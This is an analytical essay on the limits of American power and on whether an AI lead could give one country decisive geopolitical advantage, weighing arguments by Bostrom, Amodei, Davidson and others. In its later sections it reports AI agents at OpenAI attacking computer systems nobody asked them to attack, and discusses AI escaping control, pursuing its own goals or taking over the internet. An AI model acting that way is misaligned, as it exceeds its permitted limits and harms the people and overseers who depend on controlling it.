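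The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) credits the Chinese controls with helping to make Washington back down in 2025. The terms of the truce support this, since the United States gave up a measure it had adopted on national security grounds, and in return China mostly postponed controls that were three weeks old. But the United States kept withholding its best AI chips, which China wanted. Each country can now inflict heavy economic losses on the other if the dispute escalates.

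China's rare-earth chokepoint will also weaken with use. After China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan financed an Australian producer and reduced its dependence on Chinese supplies. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, an American mining company, and guaranteed it a minimum price. New mines and refineries take years to build, so China will keep much of its leverage for now.

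### The dollar's durability

Sanctions do not seem to be driving the world quickly away from the dollar. Its share of central bank reserves has fallen somewhat, and its use elsewhere has fallen very little. The reserve shares in the table come from IMF data reported in Berliner Zeitung's *Dedollarisierung ohne Ausverkauf* (2026), and the payment shares from SWIFT data in News' *US dollars share of global reserves shrinks amid policy uncertainty* (2026).

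| | Dollar | Euro | Yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign exchange reserves, June 2026 | 56.7% | 20.6% | 2.1% |
| International payments over SWIFT, December 2025 | 50.5% | 21.9% | 2.7% |

The dollar was on one side of 89.2% of currency trades in April 2025. Its share of official reserves has fallen from about 71% in 1999, but the decline began long before the sanctions on Russia, and much of it comes from central banks buying smaller currencies such as the Canadian and Australian dollars. In the second quarter of 2026 the share fell because central banks added euros, while their dollar holdings stayed at about $7.5 trillion. Brad Setser and Alex Etra argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026) that governments have moved dollars out of official reserves and into state banks and pension funds, which the IMF figures don't cover.

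These statistics also miss some of the movement away from the dollar. The reserve shares exclude gold, and Varghese reports in *US dollar loosens grip on central bank reserves worldwide* that central banks now hold more gold than US Treasury bonds, though a higher gold price explains part of that. SWIFT data exclude payments made over other networks, which are the payments a sanctioned country is most likely to make.

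The dollar can therefore remain dominant while sanctions lose force against the countries that matter most. Russia found enough buyers, banks and suppliers outside American reach to pay for a war without having to replace the dollar worldwide.

American economic leverage can make a rival poorer, slow its access to technology and sometimes bring a weaker country to the negotiating table, as it did with Iran, but it has not made a great power give up a vital interest. The nearest exception is the Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States withheld financial support during a run on the pound and Britain withdrew its troops from Egypt. Britain was an ally that depended on American money, and leaving Egypt did not threaten its survival. Russia and China depend on the United States much less, and their leaders care far more about Ukraine and Taiwan than Britain's leaders cared about the canal.

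## Allies, voters and the choice not to dominate

The United States also does not dominate the world because it has often chosen not to use its full power. It gave allies a say in how it used its power, asked their permission to operate from their territory, and ended wars it had the means to continue. Scholars disagree about how much of this was real restraint.

### Binding power in institutions

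A country that has just won a major war can dominate weaker states, go home, or try to turn its advantage into an order that lasts. For the order to last, weaker states must believe that the winner will neither exploit nor abandon them, but a strong state can easily break its promises. In *Power and liberal order* (2005), the political scientist John Ikenberry argues that the United States made its promises credible after 1945 by tying itself to institutions such as NATO and the IMF.

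He describes two bargains. In the "realist" bargain, the United States gave its partners protection and access to its market, and they supported it diplomatically and militarily. In the "liberal" bargain, they accepted American leadership, and the United States agreed to consult them and follow common rules. They had less reason to resist American power when it was "caged in institutions". The openness of American politics also helped, because foreign governments could see decisions coming and lobby to change them.

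NATO is the best example for this argument. In 1949 the United States promised to treat an attack on any member as an attack on all, and it later put large forces in Europe under a joint command. Many realists expected the alliance to decline after the Soviet Union collapsed. Ikenberry replied in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (1998) that they had overlooked how institutions bind their members. NATO has since grown from 16 members to 32.

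Realists answer that the United States restrained itself only where it gave up little by doing so. John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own on what states do. The end of the Bretton Woods monetary system supports this view. The United States had promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce, but by 1971 those governments held far more dollars than it could redeem. On 15 August President Nixon suspended the exchange and put a 10% surcharge on imports without consulting the allies. He lifted the surcharge in December, after they agreed to let their currencies rise against the dollar.

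Ikenberry concedes that the United States was "deeply ambivalent" about letting institutions dictate its policies. In East Asia it mostly made separate agreements with each ally, so it was always the much stronger party. That fits the realist view, because the United States bound itself least where its partners had the least bargaining power. NATO after 1991 is harder for realists to explain, since the United States kept promising to fight for countries it no longer needed against a rival superpower. Realists can reply that the alliance let the United States keep influence in Europe without giving up much. Institutions seem to have made it harder for the United States to act alone, but they did not prevent it.

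### Permission to operate abroad

The United States also depends on allies for military bases. In *U.S. Overseas Basing*, Nicastro and Tilghman (2024) counted at least 128 American bases in at least 51 foreign countries. Only those in Syria and at Guantanamo Bay in Cuba operated without the host government's consent. Some hosts also pay much of the cost. Between 2016 and 2019, Japan contributed $12.6 billion, equal to about 60% of what the Pentagon committed to its presence there.

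A host can withdraw its consent. France expelled American forces in 1966, and Niger's military government did the same in 2024. A host may also refuse to let the United States use its bases during a war because it fears attack. The Philippines has bases that could be important in a war over Taiwan, but President Marcos said in 2023 that the United States could not use them for "offensive action". The Iran war has made this fear more reasonable. *The U.S. Military Struggles to Protect Its Bases Amid Failing Iran War* (Turse, 2026) describes American outposts from Jordan to Britain as increasingly vulnerable.

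American intelligence and sanctions also depend on allies' consent. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought American strikes on the boats were illegal. Most of the Russian central bank reserves that Western governments froze in 2022 were in the EU, mainly at the Belgian securities depository Euroclear, so the United States could not have frozen them alone.

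### Turkey in 2003

Turkey's refusal to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory shows both the power and the limits of a host's veto. The Pentagon wanted to send the 4th Infantry Division and part of the 101st Airborne Division through Turkey to take Mosul and Kirkuk, and then move south. After three months of talks, the plan involved about 62,000 troops, 255 aircraft and 65 helicopters. According to Wiener Zeitung's *USA müssen Strategie für Irak-Krieg neu überdenken*, the United States offered $15 billion in aid and was so confident of approval that dozens of ships carrying equipment were already waiting off the Turkish coast.

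On 1 March 2003 the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 for the motion, with 19 abstentions, but it failed because it needed a majority of the 533 members present, or 267 votes. In *Iraq*, Migdalovitz (2003) attributed the result to divisions in the ruling party, inexperienced leaders and overwhelming public opposition to the war.

Washington then pressed Turkey to reverse the vote. Wiener Zeitung's *Erdogan war mit Ultimatum noch vor Saddam Hussein dran* reported that Secretary of State Colin Powell gave the government 72 hours to obtain parliament's approval and demanded a binding answer within five hours. He promised to honour the earlier offers if Turkey agreed and warned of serious damage to relations if it refused. The newspaper thought another refusal unlikely. On 20 March parliament opened Turkish airspace to American aircraft but still did not admit the invasion force.

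The 4th Infantry Division's equipment had to go to Kuwait instead, and the division reached Iraq after Baghdad had fallen. About 1,000 American paratroopers and Kurdish militias opened a much smaller northern front. Turkey lost the large aid package, although Congress approved a smaller one, according to the same Congressional Research Service report. Turkey depended on the United States, yet it refused a request that Washington considered vital and survived the consequences. But its refusal changed only how the United States fought, since the invasion went ahead and succeeded.

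### Allied trust in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, Spain barred the United States from using the bases at Rota and Morón for the war with Iran, and later closed its airspace to aircraft taking part. According to Kurdistan24's *Spain Denies U.S. Access to Airspace and Military Bases for Iran Operations*, 15 American tanker aircraft left for France and Germany. The United States had also considered placing bombers in Spain, but based them at Fairford in England instead, after some initial British resistance.

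President Trump threatened to stop all trade with Spain, and a White House official told Fox News that the United States did not need help "from Spain or anyone else" (*Key US ally blocks airspace to military flights over Iran*). By the end of March Trump had not carried out the threat. 444.hu noted that it would be hard to single out Spain because EU members conduct trade policy jointly (*Az iráni háború miatt Spanyolország lezárja a légterét az amerikai hadsereg előtt*, 2026). In August the United States was even expanding Morón air base in Spain to handle more B-52 bombers (Altman and Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain*).

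Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, was much friendlier to Trump, but her government also refused to let American military aircraft stop in Sicily on their way to the Middle East. Uses outside the existing agreement require parliamentary approval, and the request came after the aircraft had taken off. *Italy turns away Middle East-bound US military aircraft from Sicily stopover* (Kington, 2026) also reports that most Italian voters opposed the war. Secretary of State Marco Rubio responded to the European refusals by saying that the United States would have to re-examine NATO after the war, Kyunghyang Shinmun reported in *스페인, 미국 군용기 영공 통과도 불허···“전적으로 불법, 불의한 전쟁*.

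Trust in the United States had fallen before the war began. In the Pew Research Center's survey of 24 countries in spring 2025, a median of 34% had confidence in Trump to do the right thing in world affairs. The share of Canadians with a favourable view of the United States fell from 54% to 34% in a year. In a European Council on Foreign Relations poll published in January 2026, only 16% of EU respondents called the United States an ally, although many more considered it a necessary partner.

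Governments have also changed their defence plans. In March 2025 Germany exempted most defence spending from its constitutional limit on borrowing, and budgeted about €108 billion for defence in 2026, up from about €86 billion the year before. The EU created a €150 billion fund to lend its members money for weapons. Outside Europe, Turkey's parliament ratified a defence pact with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan in November 2026, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Turkish parliament approves Mecca defense pact amid Middle East war* (2026). All three are long-standing American partners, and the pact does not include the United States.

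Distrust explains only part of Europe's rearmament, and an ally can refuse a request without having a strong army. Spain, for example, has for years spent less on defence than NATO wanted. But allies that depend less on American protection will have less to lose by refusing.

### Casualties, taxes and elections

American voters have usually supported wars at the start and turned against them later. The table gives the share of Americans who told the polling company Gallup that sending troops had been a mistake.

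| | Near the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 24% (August 1965) | 61% (May 1971) |
| Afghanistan | 9% (November 2001) | 49% (February 2014) |
| Iraq | 23% (March 2003) | 63% (April 2008) |

The political scientist John Mueller found in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973) that support for the Korean and Vietnam wars fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold, so an increase from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered support as much as an increase from 10,000 to 100,000. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argued in *Success Matters* (2005) that Americans will tolerate many more casualties if they expect to win. The two findings are compatible, because a long war with rising casualties also gives voters reason to doubt that it will succeed.

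Public opinion limits wars slowly. American troops stayed in Afghanistan for another seven years after about half the public called the war a mistake. Congress can stop a war by refusing to pay for it, as it did when it banned American combat in Indochina from August 1973. Congress has been much less effective at preventing wars. Presidents fought in Korea, Kosovo and Libya without its authorisation.

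Elections also make American promises less reliable. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. In this case, open politics mainly gave allies advance warning of the next reversal, rather than the reassurance Ikenberry expected.

Money also limits American ambitions, though the limit is largely political. In 2024 the federal government spent about $881 billion on interest and $874 billion on defence, on a narrower definition of defence than SIPRI uses. These figures come from a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, which Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) presents in Chinese. The three writers argue that a great power can have any two of technological leadership, global commitments and generous welfare, but will struggle to afford all three. Britain nearly doubled its naval spending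 between 1900 and 1914 while introducing old-age pensions. After 1945, with public debt at about 249% of output, it built a welfare state and gave up most of its empire.

The United States could spend much more on its military than it does. It spent about 9% of its output on defence in 1968, compared with 3.1% in 2025. Returning to 9% would require much higher taxes, large cuts to pensions and health care, or still more borrowing. Voters would probably reject any of these unless they saw a serious threat.

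### The 2025 National Security Strategy

The Trump administration has rejected global domination as a goal. In the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), it accused earlier leaders of seeking permanent domination of the whole world, which it called a "fundamentally undesirable and impossible goal". It argued that they had overestimated both the public's willingness to carry global burdens and the country's ability to pay for a large welfare state and a huge military at the same time. It promised a "predisposition to non-interventionism" and expected NATO allies to spend 5% of GDP on defence.

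The same document also sets more ambitious goals. The administration wanted the world's most powerful military, and it wanted American technology and standards, particularly in AI, to "drive the world forward". It also claimed preeminence in the Western Hemisphere, where it would deny outside competitors military positions and control of strategic assets. In *Breaking down Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy*, Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found the strategy incoherent. Beijing Review (2025), a Chinese state magazine, described the strategy as reaffirming the pursuit of global domination. That goes too far, since the administration disclaimed this aim and planned to shift burdens to allies. But it did want the United States to dominate its own region and remain the strongest country everywhere else.

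The administration has been quite interventionist since then. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but left most of his government in place under his vice-president. That month Trump also threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his demand for Greenland, then dropped the threat within days. The attack on Venezuela fits the strategy's claim to the hemisphere, but the Iran war fits the strategy badly because the administration had promised to avoid "forever wars" in the Middle East. In both countries, however, it tried to coerce the government into changing its behaviour and was unwilling to take on the burden of occupying and governing the country.

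### What it could not do and what it would not do

Patel, Hansmeyer and colleagues argue in *American Hegemony at a Critical Juncture, Lessons from History's Great Powers* that a leading state needs exceptional capacity, the will to lead and followers who consent. The United States lacks the capacity to disarm Russia or occupy China. It could have kept several thousand soldiers in Afghanistan after 2021, or spent 9% of its output on defence, but it lacked the will. Spain's refusal was a failure of consent. The United States could have taken the Spanish bases by force, but that would have meant attacking an ally and probably wrecking NATO.

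A new capability directly changes only what a country can do, not whether its president wants to rule foreign countries or its voters would accept the burden. Truman's government, for example, rejected preventive war while the United States had a nuclear monopoly. If private companies controlled the capability, as they control the leading AI systems, the government would also need their cooperation.

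But much of this reluctance depends on how difficult coercion is. The United States left Afghanistan because most Americans thought the war was not worth the lives and money it took, and it has consulted allies partly because it needed their bases, money and support. A technology that let it fight without American casualties or foreign bases would make coercion easier and allies less necessary. If the realists are right that the United States restrained itself only where it gave up little by doing so, some of that restraint would also disappear.

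## Six tests for an AI advantage of a new kind

An AI advantage would differ in kind from earlier American advantages if it removed the limits that kept the United States from turning those advantages into control. Each limit suggests a test. For example, rivals caught up with American technology, so an AI lead would have to grow faster than they could copy it. The six tests in the table are a synthesis of this history, not an established theory, and another analyst might reasonably divide the limits differently.

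| Test | An AI lead would pass if | It would fail if |
|---|---|---|
| Widening | the leader's AI, economy and weapons pulled further ahead each year | rivals matched each new system before the leader gained much from it |
| Disarming | no nuclear rival could expect even a few warheads to reach the leader's cities | the leader still avoided direct war with Russia or China for fear of retaliation |
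| Replacing people | machines could fight, police foreign territory and run factories with few people | the leader still needed large armies, local collaborators or workers it did not have |
| Independence | no other country could stop the leader from building and using its AI | a foreign supplier or host government could halt it by refusing |
| Timing | the lead became decisive before rivals could copy, sabotage or attack it | rivals noticed in time and did one of these successfully |
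| Command | the government could direct the systems, and they carried out its orders in war | a company could refuse, or the systems pursued other goals |

### What passing would take

Widening is hard to measure because faster progress can increase a lead in capability while the lead in time stays the same. Suppose a rival is always six months behind. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. But capability has no natural unit, and a rival can defend itself without equaling the leader.

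It also matters which rivals fall behind. Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that countries such as India and Japan may never catch up if AI learns to improve itself and still requires enormous amounts of energy, computing power and capital. But he counts China as one of the two leaders, so this would not give the United States control over its main rival. RAND has studied the economics of when an early lead in AGI lasts and when it fades.

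AI might pass the disarming test by finding a rival's hidden submarines and launchers, disabling its command system or helping to shoot down its missiles. The rival would also have to know that it had lost its deterrent. A government that wrongly believed it could retaliate would still refuse demands, and might start a war that the country leading in AI had thought impossible. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. If more countries and groups could do catastrophic damage, the United States would be further from dominance than it is now.

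Replacing people with AI would matter most when occupying a country. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, argues that authoritarian governments have always needed human enforcers and that powerful AI may remove this need. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Both warnings are about repression at home, but a foreign occupier must do much of the same work. Watching and killing people is probably the easier part. An occupier also has to keep the water running, settle disputes and find out whom it can trust, which American forces struggled to do in Iraq and Afghanistan.

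A country can be independent without making everything itself. A supplier poses little threat if it would lose too much by refusing to sell, and a large stock of chips would protect the leader for a while. American AI companies currently depend on chips from Taiwan, so the United States could not pass this test alone today.

An AI advantage passes the timing test only if the leader can turn its AI into a decisive capability before rivals notice and respond effectively. Secrecy can delay their response, but *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), expects China to follow American AI development closely and describes Chinese espionage as advanced. A rival also doesn't have to match the leader's technology to respond. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites a warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American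 AI effort if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

Command requires control of both people and machines. The government has to control the companies that build the systems, and Segal considers it unsettled whether firms or the state will govern AI. The systems also have to do what they are told. As the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) pointed out in March, making a system more capable helps if it fails because it is incompetent, but can make matters worse if it has learned the wrong objective. An army of systems with the wrong objective might be more dangerous to its owner than no AI army.

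### How earlier advantages score

| | Nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949 | Precision warfare after 1991 | The dollar | The alliance network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widening | No: the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 | Partly: the lead lasted about two decades | No: its share of reserves has fallen since 1999 | Partly: NATO doubled its membership, but China grew faster |
| Disarming | Partly: no rival had the bomb, but the Soviet army could overrun Western Europe | No | No | No |
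| Replacing people | No: bombs could not occupy territory | Partly: it took fewer troops to win battles, but not to govern | No: sanctions need no troops but control no territory | Partly: allies supplied some of the troops |
| Independence | Partly: most bombers needed foreign bases | Partly: many operations needed foreign bases | Partly: Europe hosts SWIFT and Euroclear | No: allies can refuse |
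| Timing | No: few bombs were ready before the Soviet test | Partly: it beat Iraq's army within weeks, but China had decades to adapt | Partly: a freeze takes effect at once, but Russia had years to prepare | No: alliances take years to build |
| Command | Yes | Yes | Mostly: American banks must obey, but some foreign banks evade | No: allies decide for themselves |

These scores are judgements, and several of the "partly" entries could move up or down. The disarming row is the most important. The nuclear monopoly came closest to passing, while the other three left Russian and Chinese nuclear forces untouched. After 1991 the United States had precision weapons, the dollar and its allies all at once, and even together they could not prevent a nuclear-armed state from retaliating.

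Earlier weapons passed the command test so easily that it needed little thought, because the government owned the bombs and a bomb has no goals of its own. AI could do better than any earlier advantage on the tests of widening and of replacing people, but worse on command.

### Bostrom and Amodei on decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that AI could give a single project a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world. His argument depends mainly on how fast AI improves. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, a project that was only a few months ahead could complete that transition before any rival came close. If the transition took decades, rivals would have time to copy the technology, steal it or join forces, and a single project would be unlikely to get so far ahead.

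Bostrom thought the United States might have been able to take control of the world while it had a nuclear monopoly. It would have had to build up its arsenal quickly, then threaten or attack any country that started its own bomb programme. The Harmon committee was pessimistic about what atomic attacks could achieve, which makes his view doubtful. Bostrom also noted that human governments hold back from such attempts because they fear the consequences, doubt their chances and disagree among themselves. An AI with its own goals might have none of these inhibitions, so the system most capable of gaining a decisive advantage might also be the hardest for a government to command.

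Leopold Aschenbrenner bases an argument about American policy on this idea in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that a country can fall behind in one or two weapons, such as stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles, and still keep the military balance. But in his view, whoever leads in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will have a decisive military advantage.

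Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposed an "entente strategy" for democracies. A coalition would secure the AI supply chain, build powerful systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" as a threat, and offer other countries a share of the benefits as an incentive to join. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually prefer to accept the same offer. Amodei thought that even a temporary lead might be enough to start this process, and that in the best case it could lead to an "eternal 1991".

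Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, equates this with Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, but Amodei's goal was more modest. In 1991 the United States had no equal, yet it could not dictate to Russia or China. The entente strategy also relies on adversaries deciding that a deal is better than holding out, but North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite isolation, poverty and repeated offers of aid. Amodei did not explain how military superiority would overcome nuclear retaliation.

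Amodei made a stronger claim in June 2026. He imagines a data centre with the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, of whom 10 million could work on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, 10 million on weapons research and so on. He suggests that a war between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind could be like Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. The comparison assumes that the leader could turn ideas into weapons within those three years. The Marines were strong because factories had built ships, rifles and aircraft in huge numbers. The comparison also leaves out retaliation, since swordsmen could not have responded to an attack by destroying American cities.

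In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) put more weight on control. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. An incident at OpenAI, in which a group of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. So he called for slower progress, with independent evaluators inside AI companies, agreement among companies in democracies and, if possible, agreement with authoritarian governments.

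The essay shows that two of the tests conflict, because time spent on making AI obey uses up the lead over China. Bauschard reports that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead, because he thinks Chinese projects with a lead could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. If the American lead is short, there may be too little time to make AI obey.

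### Objections to Amodei's case

Bauschard agrees that the United States should keep up with China but finds the step from an AI lead to military domination "more asserted than demonstrated". One country could lead in AI models while another led in robots, drones or factories. He also asks whether the advantage would be large enough to defeat the other side's countermeasures, and whether it would last beyond the next model release. These questions apply equally to an American lead. Amodei partly answers the point about factories, because he expects AI to work on drone manufacture and other production. But building hundreds of factories would take a country much longer than using AI to improve their design.

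The coalition itself has critics. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that developing countries are unlikely to cooperate with a system that advanced economies design and then present to them. Current Affairs calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies simplistic, and objects to giving more power to a government that has just invaded another country. American relations with allies in 2025 and 2026 support both objections, because even Spain and Italy refused to help with the Iran war. A coalition could still form if its members feared China more than they distrusted the United States.

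The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He argues that both sides lose an AI race if either builds an AI that nobody can control, unlike an ordinary arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. His conclusion follows if control is very unlikely. If developers have a fair chance of achieving control, a government might still rather take the risk itself than leave it to a rival.

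AI companies also have a financial interest in the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they have used competition with China to argue for military contracts and lighter regulation. This financial interest is a reason to be cautious about their claims, but it doesn't explain why Amodei now wants to slow down his own industry.

### Turning AI into power

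CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, assumes for the sake of argument that AGI exists or soon will. It defines AGI as AI that can reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. It argues that even under that assumption, AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A government would have to find valuable tasks that the systems could perform, deploy the systems on a useful scale and get better value from them than from other methods. In some cases this might not work.

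CNAS names five ways AGI could affect the balance of power between the United States and China. It could raise economic growth and production, give a country more influence over the information people receive around the world, and provide new military capabilities. It could also escape control or act against its makers' intentions. Finally, it could have political effects, and CNAS recommends programmes to protect social cohesion from them. Because of the last two, a country could build AGI first and end up weaker.

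The framework rests on what CNAS calls "informed speculation", so it is more useful as a guide to what might happen than as evidence of what will. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first, and to rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing it. If those plans make sense for Washington, Beijing can make them too, and an American lead would then have to survive both theft and sabotage.

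Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. Researchers can improve AI methods quickly, but companies must turn them into products, and people and organisations must change how they work to use those products. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric power, because their owners had to redesign buildings and production around electric motors.

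If AI follows this pattern, the United States will have to wait decades for most of the economic gains, and rivals will have that time to catch up. AI would then probably fail the widening and timing tests. It might do better on the command test, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI systems by monitoring and restricting them, as they do with other complex technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing for the economy than for weapons. The atomic bomb changed international politics before any country had a nuclear power station. An AI system that could find submarines or disable enemy communications would need only one user. AI research may also escape the usual delays, because the companies that build the systems can adopt them first. Amodei, who has inside knowledge but also a commercial interest, describes AI speeding up its own development in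 this way. Rapid progress in AI models does not by itself refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected methods to improve faster than adoption.

### Which tests are necessary

American dominance in the strict sense requires both disarming and command. As long as Russia and China can destroy American cities, they can refuse American demands. And if a company or the AI itself decides what the systems do, the United States government is not in charge.

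Timing is nearly as important. A rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a strong reason to act first, so the leader would have to move before the rival understood the danger or be so far ahead that no response could work.

The lead does not strictly have to widen, because a country could use a temporary lead to stop others from catching up. IAPS describes a country with a large lead interfering with its adversaries' AI development while it builds up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. But interfering with China's AI programme could start a war between nuclear powers, so this route still requires disarming the rival.

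Independence matters only while the leader needs other countries' supplies or territory. A coalition could also pass the test, as Amodei hopes, but the United States would then have to share power with the other members.

A leader that could threaten a defenceless government might not need to replace people with machines. Japan's government surrendered in 1945 and helped the occupiers keep order. But if a defeated government collapsed or its people resisted, the leader would need millions of soldiers, or machines that could do their work.

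Disarming, timing and command together might therefore be enough for the United States to force a great power to accept particular demands. Controlling that power for years would probably also require machines to replace people, and either a widening lead or a way to keep rivals' AI permanently weak.

AI that passed the widening and replacing-people tests would make a large difference even if it disarmed no one. If it also passed the command test, the United States could have a far larger economy and perhaps occupy a country like Iran without sending a large army. Russia and China could still refuse its demands. Weaker states would have an even stronger incentive to seek nuclear weapons, for the reasons Monteiro gives.

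The chance of passing several tests depends on how closely they are related. Suppose, for illustration, that the disarming, timing and command tests each had a 50% chance of being passed. If they were independent, the chance of passing all three would be 12.5%. A single breakthrough in AI capability could decide both disarming and timing, which would raise the combined chance. But if AI capable of disarming a great power were also harder to control, the combined chance could be lower than 12.5%.

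## Whether an AI lead would widen or fade

An AI lead would widen only if it grew faster than rivals could copy it. It might, because AI could help the leader make its next advance sooner and pay for more chips and factories.

### How a larger economy could pull away

Economic growth has been roughly exponential in recent history, meaning that output rises by a similar percentage each year. If the United States and Britain both grow by 2% a year, the ratio between their economies stays the same.

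In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the AI researcher Tom Davidson argues that AGI could change this. He has in mind AI that automates physical as well as cognitive work. Today a country cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI, it could spend the output on chips and robots, which would produce more output and pay for still more chips and robots. Growth would then speed up as the economy became larger. Davidson represents this with the formula

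Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y(t) is output after t years, Y₀ is output at the start, and k sets how strongly size adds to growth. At any moment the growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate.

Suppose two blocs start with outputs of 60 and 40, k is 0.001, and they neither trade nor copy each other.

| Year | Larger bloc: output | Larger bloc: growth rate | Smaller bloc: output | Smaller bloc: growth rate | Larger bloc's share |
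|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 6% | 40 | 4% | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 15% | 67 | 6.7% | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 60% | 100 | 10% | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 150% | 111 | 11% | 93% |

Under the formula, the larger bloc's output becomes infinite before year 17. That is impossible, so the formula can apply only until land, energy or materials run short. Davidson calculates that economies would have to double every couple of years for one country to produce nearly everything. He thinks they could eventually double in weeks, but acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

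### Trade and self-sufficiency

One of Davidson's objections to his own argument is that countries trade, so a group of small economies can grow like one large one. If the United States had a quarter of world output and everyone else traded as a single bloc, the American share would fall from 25% to 10% in ten years under the same formula. A country therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

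Davidson thinks an American lead in AI could achieve this. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The comparison makes sense only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, because eight times the current American share of about a quarter would be 200%. The ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73% of world output. Even this comparison is generous, because Britain started with a very small share and the United States already has a large one.

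The United States could also form a bloc with its allies. Davidson says that together they already produce more than half of world output, which is true at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity (PPP), the United States and the EU produce about 28%, and adding Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia still leaves the bloc well short of half. PPP is probably the better guide to how many factories and power stations each side could build.

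Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Only the Dutch company ASML, for instance, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would keep its share, and it would recover quickly if growth were fast enough. An economy that doubles every year would make up the loss in about 19 months, while one growing at 3% a year would need 37 years. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

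This answer is weaker if the losses are unequal. A leader that ran short of chips could lose more than countries that had to do without its software, because its AI runs on chips.

### Whether rivals could copy fast enough

Davidson considers copying the most serious objection. A company that announces a new method tells its competitors that the method works. Competitors can also train their own models on the outputs of a commercial AI system and take apart chips and robots. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying and improving American training methods.

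The leader would also have a strong financial reason to share its technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and AI would be worth more combined with them. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to build better robots in German factories. American companies might earn most of the profit, but the robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation there. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made the United States richer.

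Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop other countries from copying it. He thinks the United States and its allies would most likely make this effort, by extending their controls on AI chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in a coup might also attempt it. America's partners might worry about being excluded next. Davidson points out that if 51 of 100 equal participants outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. He thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold the bloc together.

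Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, thinks Davidson overestimates how much rivals would gain by copying the leader. He argues that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed, however fast the leader's AI is working. If AI lets the leader make a century of ordinary progress in a year, and foreign engineers need a year to reproduce a new product, their copy is a century out of date when they finish it. At that rate, a six-month lead is worth 50 years of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo also expects leaks to decline, because few people would still know the important secrets once AI did the research. He thinks even a country as small as Israel might outgrow the rest of the world if it had a six-month lead and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

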